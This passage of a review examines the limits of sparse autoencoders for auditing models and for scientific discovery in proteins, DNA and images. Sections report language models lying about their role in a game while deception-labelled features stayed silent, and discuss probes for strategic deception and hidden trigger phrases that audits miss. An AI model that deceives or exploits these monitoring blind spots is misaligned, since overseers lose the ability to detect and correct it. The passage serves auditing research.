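Two dictionaries can also share few features and still cover many of the same concepts. The nine-feature dictionary of coloured shapes has no feature for "blue", but an auditor could still detect blue from the three features for blue shapes. Low overlap is therefore a sign that a dictionary may be missing concepts, but it doesn't measure how many are missing.

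Even a fixed SAE can give different readings after a model changes slightly. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same SAE on Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding. With 6-bit weights, only 51.3 percent of the active features kept nearly the same firing pattern, which Duan defined as a correlation above 0.9. The rest matched their original patterns less closely, though none had a correlation below 0.5. The model's text prediction changed little, getting 4 percent worse on one measurement and better on another. A laboratory that audits the original model but releases the rounded one would need to repeat the search on the rounded one, whereas a hypothesis drawn from the original features can still be tested in the usual way.

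Discovery suffers when a published finding depends on a particular feature. If researchers report that a certain feature performs a step in a model's reasoning, a team that trains its own SAE may have no such feature to examine. Anyone can check a finding about the data itself, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks, without the SAE. Sharing the dictionary lets others repeat the analysis, but then everyone relies on the same seed. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between those SAEs may come partly from their common starting point.

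Other interpretability methods have similar problems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran circuit-finding methods on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The circuits varied considerably across samples and also changed with the search settings. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their results are. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared directly because of the methods used.

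### Independent tests and knockoffs

The best defense of using SAEs for discovery is that a good test on fresh data guards against false findings, whichever seed produced the feature. But to justify the resources it takes, an SAE still has to suggest better candidates than a method that needs fewer.

Fresh data are not always available, and statistical methods can then limit the damage from testing many features at once. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies one such method, called knockoffs, to an SAE on Pythia 70M. The aim is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of selected features that have no real connection to the outcome. Here the outcome is whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The procedure has five steps:

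1. Record feature strengths on 4,096 labelled sentences and keep the 512 features with the highest average strength.
2. For each feature, generate a knockoff, a column of artificial strengths that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but contains no further information about the labels.
3. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
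4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the original feature's weight: Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.
5. Find the smallest cut-off *t* that satisfies the condition below, and select every feature whose *W* is at least *t*.

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The method works because a feature with no real connection to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. Enkhbayar's cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The condition allows at most 11 features to have values of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.093.

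The guarantee limits the share of false features only on average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these 129 features could be false. It also requires knockoffs that accurately imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75 percent of features that did not pass carry no relevant signal. The procedure doesn't show that, because a feature can also fail when its signal is weak or when another feature carries the same information. Treating the rejected features as irrelevant is the same mistake as treating a clean audit as proof of safety.

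Knockoffs also cannot distinguish a learned feature from an artefact. A random direction that happens to track sentiment has a real association with the label, so it can correctly pass the test. The method protects researchers from chance correlations in their sample, but showing that training the SAE helped still requires a comparison with random dictionaries.

### What a high ranking leaves open

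Researchers often want to know which features affect a model's behaviour, but a feature can be strongly associated with a behaviour without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examines this difference. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features for the task. Switching off the feature it ranked first barely changed the probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

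They also prove that such gaps are unavoidable in general. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation *x*, and let *v* be a direction perpendicular to every difference between the activations the researcher has observed. Now define a second function, where x₁ is any observed activation:

G(x) = F(x) + v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so F and G give identical outputs. But if the researcher changes an activation by an amount *u*, as in steering, the effects under F and G differ by v·u. Any score based only on observed activations and outputs is the same for both functions. It therefore cannot determine the effect of the change unless *u* stays within the range of variation already observed. This applies to correlations, differences between averages and probe weights.

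With access to the model's weights, researchers can escape this limit by calculating the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. This takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested it on four combinations of model and SAE. In cases where switching off a single feature had some effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect 91 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 percent for linear probes. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, which may partly explain why the probes did worse than chance.

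Guo and colleagues point out that methods such as Enkhbayar's, which control errors in selection, leave these effects untested. This doesn't stop someone studying headlines from testing a hypothesis on readers. But explaining a model's behaviour requires intervening on the model, and gradients can help choose which features to try. On held-out prompts, the features that Guo and colleagues chose by gradient had larger effects when switched off than those chosen by correlations or probe weights.

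## Rare concepts and features that fail to fire

Gradients and knockoffs can only rank the features that a dictionary contains. They don't help when a concept has no feature, or when its feature stays at zero while the concept is present. Both failures are tolerable in discovery, but they undermine a clean audit, whose value depends on coverage (whether the concept has a feature) and sensitivity (whether that feature fires when the concept is present). Researchers have measured both, but mostly on harmless and fairly common concepts.

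### London boroughs and chemical elements

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked for matching features in a dictionary of 34 million features, they found them for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model described these features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This method would miss a feature that ranked sixth or had a poor description, so the true share of concepts with a feature could be higher than 60 percent. It could also be lower, because a feature for only part of a concept counted as a match.

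They then searched for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Let *N* be the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency per token was slightly below

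f = 1/N

When the researchers plotted the chance of finding a feature against *f* × *N*, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Here *N* counts only live features, because many features in the larger dictionaries never fired in the sample.

| Features in dictionary | Share that never fired | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
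| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

Suppose an auditor cares about an obscure chemical that appears once per billion tokens of training text. By this relation, a dictionary needs about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had, to have an even chance of including one for that chemical. If 65 percent of the features were dead again, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. Templeton and colleagues also reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, its training data must grow in proportion to *N*. Because compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, it would rise by a factor of roughly 7,000 (83 × 83).

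Even if training produced a perfect feature for this chemical, the researchers might not notice. The chemical has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they would almost certainly count the feature as dead.

The relation has limits. A concept without its own feature can still show up through a combination of others. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but an auditor would have to notice the combination. The researchers also chose concepts that a single word expresses so that they could count them. Counting words would not show how often text involves someone behaving well because they are being watched.

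### Coverage in later work

Some of the shortfall came from dead features, which waste capacity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), up to 90 percent of the features in a large dictionary can be dead without countermeasures, but a better training recipe held the share to 7 percent in the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live features. If the two teams counted dead features the same way, the GPT-4 dictionary had more live features than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, though it was half the size. The survey also notes that a live feature does not necessarily match a concept.

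SAE features can also miss rare concepts in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features to properties that people had marked in photographs. One rare property was purple underparts on a bird, and none of the four images retrieved through its matched feature showed them. Larger dictionaries did not always match better. In one set of experiments, a common type of SAE did best with 512 features and got worse with more, while the top-*k* type broadly improved up to 2,048.

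Neither work updates the borough figure for a newer language model. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on planted features, where the right answer was known, most of the SAEs also missed nearly all the rare ones.

### Texts that should make a feature fire

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity, because measuring it requires an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, in which they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature was the most active one each time. This success reveals little about other features, since the "living room" feature failed on French text.

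In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated the test. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts on which it fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini never sees a description of the feature, so a bad description cannot lower a feature's sensitivity score.

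They tried this on an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that looked clearest to a reader, with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on at most half of the matching texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

To check whether the generated texts were at fault, people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to make a feature fire with excerpts on which it had fired. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the excerpts. Genuine excerpts, mixed in as a control, got that rating 83 percent of the time. Only one of the failed texts seemed unrelated.

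Average sensitivity was high, but it fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE.

These averages leave out the features that matter most to a safety audit. Tian and colleagues included a feature only if it provided 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens of text, so it had to fire about once every 130,000 tokens. The chemical in the earlier example is 7,500 times rarer than that. The researchers also dropped features that often stopped firing when their excerpts were shortened. This filter removed 51 percent of the features at the smallest width and 79 percent at the largest.

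On the smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it. Shortening an excerpt can remove context that a feature needs, so some of the excluded features may work well on full texts. But the figure of 0.85 to 0.87 for the widest dictionaries describes only about a fifth of the features sampled from them, and none of the rare ones. Sensitivity hardly varied with frequency among the features that passed both filters, but this is little evidence that features firing thousands of times less often are as sensitive.

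### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one reason why a feature with a clear meaning can miss cases. Feature 6510 in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seems to fire on words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short" in its various forms, fires instead and carries the information about the first letter. Switching off the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's spelling of the word, but the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that encodes the letter S.

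Training for sparsity causes this. Suppose that starting with S adds (1, 0) to an activation and that the word "short" adds (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), and two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

| | Direction of "starts with S" | Direction of "short" | Strengths on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

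The second dictionary has a lower penalty and no greater error, so training favours it. Under the top-*k* rule, it also frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

The same can happen whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial properties, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one property, present in 5 percent of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25 percent. The feature for the more common property stopped firing when both were present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and those with fewer active features. No SAE in their main comparison recognised first letters as well as a linear probe.

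These misses are dangerous for an auditor because they are systematic. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and narrower ones for phishing emails, card games and false invoices. The general feature could fire on many kinds of lie and still fail to fire on every false invoice, however many the auditor examines. The invoice feature still carries the information, but the auditor has to know that it belongs with the deception features.

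*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that sparse features may each cover a different part of a concept, so an auditor who watches a group of features and requires several to fire together misses cases. The auditor could instead flag a case when any one of them fires, but that would raise more false alarms.

### Paraphrases and the top-*k* cutoff

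A feature can also stop firing when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features still fired. Most of their experiments used top-*k* SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised *k* from 32 to 128 at the same time, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95.

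They then varied *k* and the width separately. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by about 15 percentage points on average, while changing the width shifted it by only about 2 points. The higher *k* improved reconstruction, so a researcher who judged these SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked the ones whose rare features most often failed to fire.

Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the top-*k* cutoff. When *k* is large, scores near the cutoff are close together, and rare features often rank just above it. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last rank that fires, by a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, the feature ranked 155th and no longer fired. Across the experiment, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for those farthest from it.

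Their repair adds a term to the training loss. When a feature fires on the original text, the term penalises it if its score on the paraphrase is too close to the scores of the features just below the cutoff. On texts not used to design the repair, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error. The repaired features still missed about 44 percent of the paraphrases. The gain was only 1.7 points on a Qwen model, and Gemma 2 9B showed no gain.

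Studies disagree on whether sensitivity rises when more features are active at once. Tian and colleagues found that it does, and Chanin and colleagues found the same for first letters. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features. The tests differ in several ways. Tian and colleagues mainly used SAEs that give each feature its own firing threshold, so whether one feature fires does not depend on how strongly the others activate, although their smaller top-*k* SAEs seemed to follow the same trend. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before testing. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, an auditor has no good basis for choosing the number of active features.

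"Rare" is a relative term. Huang and colleagues use it for features that fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, and they left out rarer features because they had too few examples.

### Silence while a model lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about their role helped them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In an SAE for a Gemma model, most of the features labelled as related to deception did not fire during the lies, though one about secrecy fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning such features up or down did not stop the lying.

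An auditor who relied on those labels would have missed the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they ran few trials on some models. The features may also have failed to fire for several reasons. Labels such as "misinformation in news contexts" describe text about deception, so a feature with that label could work correctly on every such text and still not fire when the model lies in a game. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack a feature for the model's own lying, or the model may not represent lying as a single direction. Better labels would help only if the dictionary contains a suitable feature.

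A second experiment may support the idea that the labels were at fault. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of feature strengths separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activations carry useful information. But the features that differed most included ones for trade execution code and quantity fields in structured data. These may have activated simply because a response contained an order.

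### Larger dictionaries

Training a larger dictionary may improve coverage, but some of the extra features go to concepts that already have one. The relation between concept frequency and dictionary size supports training a larger dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues found groups of features, such as one about earthquakes, only in their larger dictionaries. However, a single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A reader who compared the dictionaries also reported that the largest seemed to lack many of the safety-relevant features in the smallest.

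Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how training might divide an SAE's features among the properties in the data. If every property is either present or absent, an SAE with *N* features does best by giving one to each of the *N* most common properties. But some properties vary continuously, like position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with ever narrower features, which leaves fewer for rarer properties.

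In their model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common property is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a property falls as n^−β when it receives *n* features. If β is smaller than α, the number of properties that get any feature grows as

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 29 times as many properties. In one simulation with a single continuous property, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million properties. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their artificial properties also varied in strength, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra features. If real SAEs do the same, the problem would be much milder.

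The loss of sensitivity is a separate drawback. Suppose a wider dictionary raises coverage of a group of rare concepts from 0.40 to 0.60 but lowers sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.86, about the drop Tian and colleagues measured. The chance that a concept has a feature that fires on a given text containing the concept rises from 0.37 to 0.52. The wider dictionary is better for these concepts, and would be even if the added features fired on only 15 percent of the texts they should.

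For a concept common enough to have a feature in both dictionaries, the same change only makes detection worse, doubling the share of misses from 7 to 14 percent. Absorption adds to the misses, because each narrower feature in a wider dictionary can leave a gap in a broader feature. An auditor could keep both dictionaries and treat a firing in either as an alarm, which would recover some of the lost sensitivity but produce more false alarms and more features to label. This would not help with a concept too rare to have a feature in either.

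### Dangers that someone can name

Another reply is to train the SAE on text about the danger. Suppose researchers collect documents that mention the obscure chemical once in 10,000 tokens and make them 1 percent of the training text. The chemical's frequency rises from one mention per billion tokens to about one per million. By the earlier relation, a dictionary would need about a million live features, instead of a billion, for an even chance of including a feature for the chemical.

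Training the SAE on more text about the chemical works only if the chemical's frequency in the SAE's training text matters, rather than its frequency in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two, because their SAEs and the model had learned from very similar text. If the chemical appeared too rarely in the model's training text for the model to represent it clearly, more text for the SAE will not create a clear direction in the model. Targeted data helped the SAE in the 2025 auditing game, but DeepMind's SAEs still performed worse than the linear probe after extra training on chat data.

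Someone also has to know which examples to collect, and once they do, they can often label those examples and train a probe instead. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If those rates hold in use, a probe detects deception far better than the labelled features in *The Secret Agenda*.

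If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1 percent of the flagged responses an auditor had to check would be deceptive. The detection rate also applies only to the kinds of deception the researchers tested. Seth and Sankarapu add that outside auditors usually lack the access to weights, activations and test data that such probes require.

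Targeted data and probes don't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, such as a trigger phrase known only to the attacker who planted it. Auditors can't measure coverage or sensitivity directly for such a danger, because both measurements require examples of it. They could instead test harmless concepts of similar rarity, such as minor streets or obscure chemicals, and check whether the dictionary has features for them and whether those features still fire when the text is paraphrased. A poor result would be a good reason to distrust a clean audit, but a good result would be harder to interpret, since a model may not store a hidden objective the way it stores a street name.

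## How biology and vision check what the features suggest

An auditor who finds no hidden objective has little outside the model to compare that result with, but biologists usually have more. If a feature seems to mark the place where a protein binds a metal, they can look the protein up in a database, or make it in a laboratory and measure the binding. Researchers who study animals in photographs can look at the animal. Both groups can use a dictionary that misses many concepts or changes between training runs, as long as someone does the checks.

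Those checks differ in what they can establish:

- Researchers can compare a feature with an existing database. A match shows that the feature tracks something real, but also something that people already knew.
- They can test whether the feature predicts an outcome in data they have set aside. This can support a new claim, although a feature may predict an outcome without causing it.
- They can change the feature's strength inside the model and watch the output. This shows what the feature does in the model, which may itself have learned something false about nature.
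- They can make a new measurement in the laboratory or the field. This is the strongest check on a claim about nature, because nobody had the answer beforehand.

An intervention is stronger evidence than a good prediction when the claim is about how a model works, but prediction on new cases is usually stronger evidence when the claim is about proteins or patients.

### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

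InterPLM relies mostly on database matches. Simon and Zou used the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings, each with 10,240 features, on activations from 5 million protein sequences. They kept the one whose features best matched biologists' annotations.

To find matches, they took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and checked the features against 433 annotated concepts, such as binding sites and structural regions. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall inside the annotated concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them:

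F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on both halves of the data.

Simon and Zou calculated precision for each amino acid (the units that make up a protein) but recall for each annotated region. Calculating recall per amino acid would have given a very low score to features like one that fires on just two positions in a type of region hundreds of amino acids long. That feature never fired outside the region and marked it in all 45 test proteins that had it, but its recall per amino acid was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. With recall counted by region, its recall and F1 are both 1. This scoring suits a search for meaningful patterns, but it doesn't show how much of each region a feature leaves unmarked.

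The comparison between 2,548 feature matches and 46 neuron matches also needs some care, because each layer had 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25 percent of the features matched, compared with 14 percent of the neurons. The number of distinct concepts matched is a more useful comparison. Features matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts, while neurons matched 15. That is a large gain for discovery, though two thirds of the concepts still had no match.

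### False alarms and missing labels

A mismatch between a feature and a database label is sometimes more informative than a match. One InterPLM feature fires on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. Among the proteins on which it fired strongly, only one lacked the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked that protein up in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif for it. The feature had led them to a label missing from Swiss-Prot, but biologists already knew about the motif.

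Another feature fires next to known binding sites in a bacterial enzyme that transfers sugars. Simon and Zou therefore proposed binding sites at the same positions in related enzymes, where none are annotated. They say these proposals need further work to validate.

Databases are a poor guide to such cases because they are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard collection of short motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow. A feature that matches nothing in the collection may mark an unknown motif or have no biological meaning.

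Automatic descriptions also provide only limited evidence. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then predict how strongly each would activate on other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true strengths. However, Claude also saw information about each protein from the database while predicting, which may explain some of the accuracy. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a similar approach, in which researchers asked Claude to compare sparse features with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell. An accurate description shows that a feature is coherent, but this method will tend to describe the feature in terms of what biologists already know.

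Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, argue that ordinary SAE features in protein models often mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret or use to control the model. They add annotations and domain knowledge to the training and report more biologically relevant features. This should help with known concepts. But once annotations have shaped the features, a match with similar annotations is weaker evidence, and the training may favour familiar concepts over unknown ones.

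### Predicting and steering protein properties

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested predictions as well as matches. They trained top-*k* SAEs on a larger version of ESM-2, with 650 million parameters, and then linear probes on the SAE features. The probes predicted a protein's local structure, where in the cell it belongs, the temperature at which it loses its shape, and whether hamster cells can produce it. The test proteins were not close relatives of the training proteins, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising near copies.

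The probes did about as well on SAE features as on ESM-2's own activations, and better at predicting local structure in most layers. This result looks more favourable than those on language models, where SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary probes. One difference is that those classifiers could use only a few features, while Adams and colleagues gave their probes the whole dictionary.

Equal accuracy is useful here because a person can read the features the probe weights most heavily. Some of these features marked known causes of heat resistance or of a protein's location. Others had no known function, and Adams and colleagues offer them as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

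Success on held-out proteins supports the probe as a whole but is weaker evidence for any one of these features. The heat data cover 48,000 proteins from 13 species. If some of those species live in hotter places, a feature that merely detects their proteins would predict heat resistance even if the amino acids it marks don't cause it. Testing whether they do would require altering those amino acids and measuring the melting temperature again. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reaches a similar point with nanobodies, small antibody fragments. Its features captured known stabilising amino acids and some uncharacterised candidates, and experts had to interpret the features by hand.

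Interventions in these models have so far mostly confirmed simple patterns. Collagen, for example, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found three features that follow this rhythm, raised them at one glycine, and hid the amino acid three positions later. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. For comparison, they raised features that fire on any glycine, and these affected only the position where they were raised. So the three features do carry information about the repeat, a pattern biologists already knew about. Simon and Zou point out that steering more complex properties is harder because there is often no clear measure of success.

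Interventions also cannot show that a biologist needed the SAE. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes evidence that protein models mainly store which amino acids have changed together during evolution, as older statistical models do, and have not learned the physics of proteins. If so, a biologist might find some of the same motifs with the older models. Simon and Zou did not use them as baselines.

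### A prophage feature in 80 genomes

A standard tool did serve as a baseline for one well-known feature of a DNA model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers trained an SAE on layer 26 with a billion tokens of DNA, half from bacteria and similar organisms and half from more complex ones. They then searched for features that fired more in stretches containing a known biological element. Feature 19,746 fired on prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome.

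The feature also fired on some regions that geNomad, a standard tool for finding viral DNA, had not labelled. These regions contained genes typical of prophages, so geNomad may have missed prophages there. Another test was more ambiguous. Many bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, as a record of past infections. The feature fired on these pieces and still fired after the developers replaced them with scrambled DNA. The developers concluded that Evo 2 associates this kind of position with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences, but the result also means that the feature can fire where there is no viral DNA.

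In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.794 for geNomad. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it fired weakly everywhere or in the wrong places. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have seen too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that a single feature carries only part of the signal.

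This test somewhat favours the established tools. The most accurate ones look for similarity to known viral genes, and the reference set consists of prophages that people had already identified. PHASTER's developers, whose tool was also in the comparison, had annotated 23 of them by hand. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well each method would find unfamiliar prophages.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for unknown prophages, using DNA models in general rather than the SAE specifically. They reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but that were not in the reference set. They judged 22 of these to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. A 7 percent rate of likely finds can be worthwhile when a person can review every candidate, but it would be poor for a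 tool that added labels to a database automatically.

### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, points out that people can't understand a DNA sequence at a glance the way they can text or an image. Of these fields, vision is therefore the easiest one for checking features, because researchers can highlight the parts of a photograph where a feature fires and look at them.

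In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They had the model divide each image into 256 patches and recorded its final-layer activation for each patch. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations from 100 million patches of ordinary photographs. They then looked for the feature that best matched each class of object in ADE20K, a separate collection of images with hand-drawn outlines of people, toilets and other objects.

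They compared the SAEs with three older methods. K-means sorts patches into clusters, PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and SemiNMF builds activations from non-negative amounts of learned parts. Average precision measures how well a feature ranks patches with an object above those without it, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows the share of classes with a feature whose average precision was at least 0.3.

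| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best type of SAE | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The SAEs did clearly better on these measures, although k-means had the purest top matches, ahead of the ordinary SAE. Some of the advantage may come from having more features to choose from, since PCA and SemiNMF offered 256 directions for each class to match and the SAE offered 64 times as many. The baselines did not include a random dictionary of the same size as the SAE, which would have shown how much this mattered. Even the best SAE had no matching feature for about 42 percent of the classes, which would be a serious weakness in an audit.

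Beattie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56,300 photographs of fish. In another 4,600 photographs, people had marked ten body parts, and the team found a matching feature for seven of them. Parts that covered few patches were harder to recover, as researchers also found with rare concepts in language models. Beattie and colleagues suggest collecting more data on rare structures or developing SAEs that learn them more efficiently.

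Neither experiment required the researchers to choose features without knowing what they were looking for. The third came closer. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists tell local pairs of them apart by small details of the wings. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 photographs of these butterflies. For each feature, they took its highest strength anywhere in each photograph and scored how well it separated the two species:

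selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of photographs of each species, and *U* is the number of pairs, with one photograph from each species, in which the photograph of the first species has the higher strength. If that happens in 95 percent of pairs, selectivity is 0.9. Computing the score requires only the species' names, not a list of wing patterns.

An expert on these butterflies, one of the paper's authors, examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs. In every pair, the top feature marked a trait that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Across the pairs, 60 to 100 percent of the top five features marked such traits. The expert examined only high-ranked features, so these figures can't be compared with a rate for low-ranked ones.

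Of the images labelled as one species, the photograph on which a feature fired most strongly turned out to show the other species. This finding corrects a label in the collection but adds nothing to what biologists know about the butterflies. Beattie and colleagues regard their experiments as a test of the method on known traits and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

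The most ambitious claim of a new finding comes from medicine. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter DNA model from the company Prima Mente. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades uses those fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire wanted to know which properties of the fragments the classifier relied on.

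Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades contained accurate information about a fragment's length and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate which features most influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but the earlier Alzheimer's research that Goodfire cites had pointed to methylation.

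Goodfire could now test the idea without the SAE or Pleiades. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It repeatedly resampled the training data from 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90 percent of the time. It then built a simple classifier from these 11 and tested how well it detected Alzheimer's among 25 people from a different study. Goodfire built classifiers from older kinds of biomarker in the same way.

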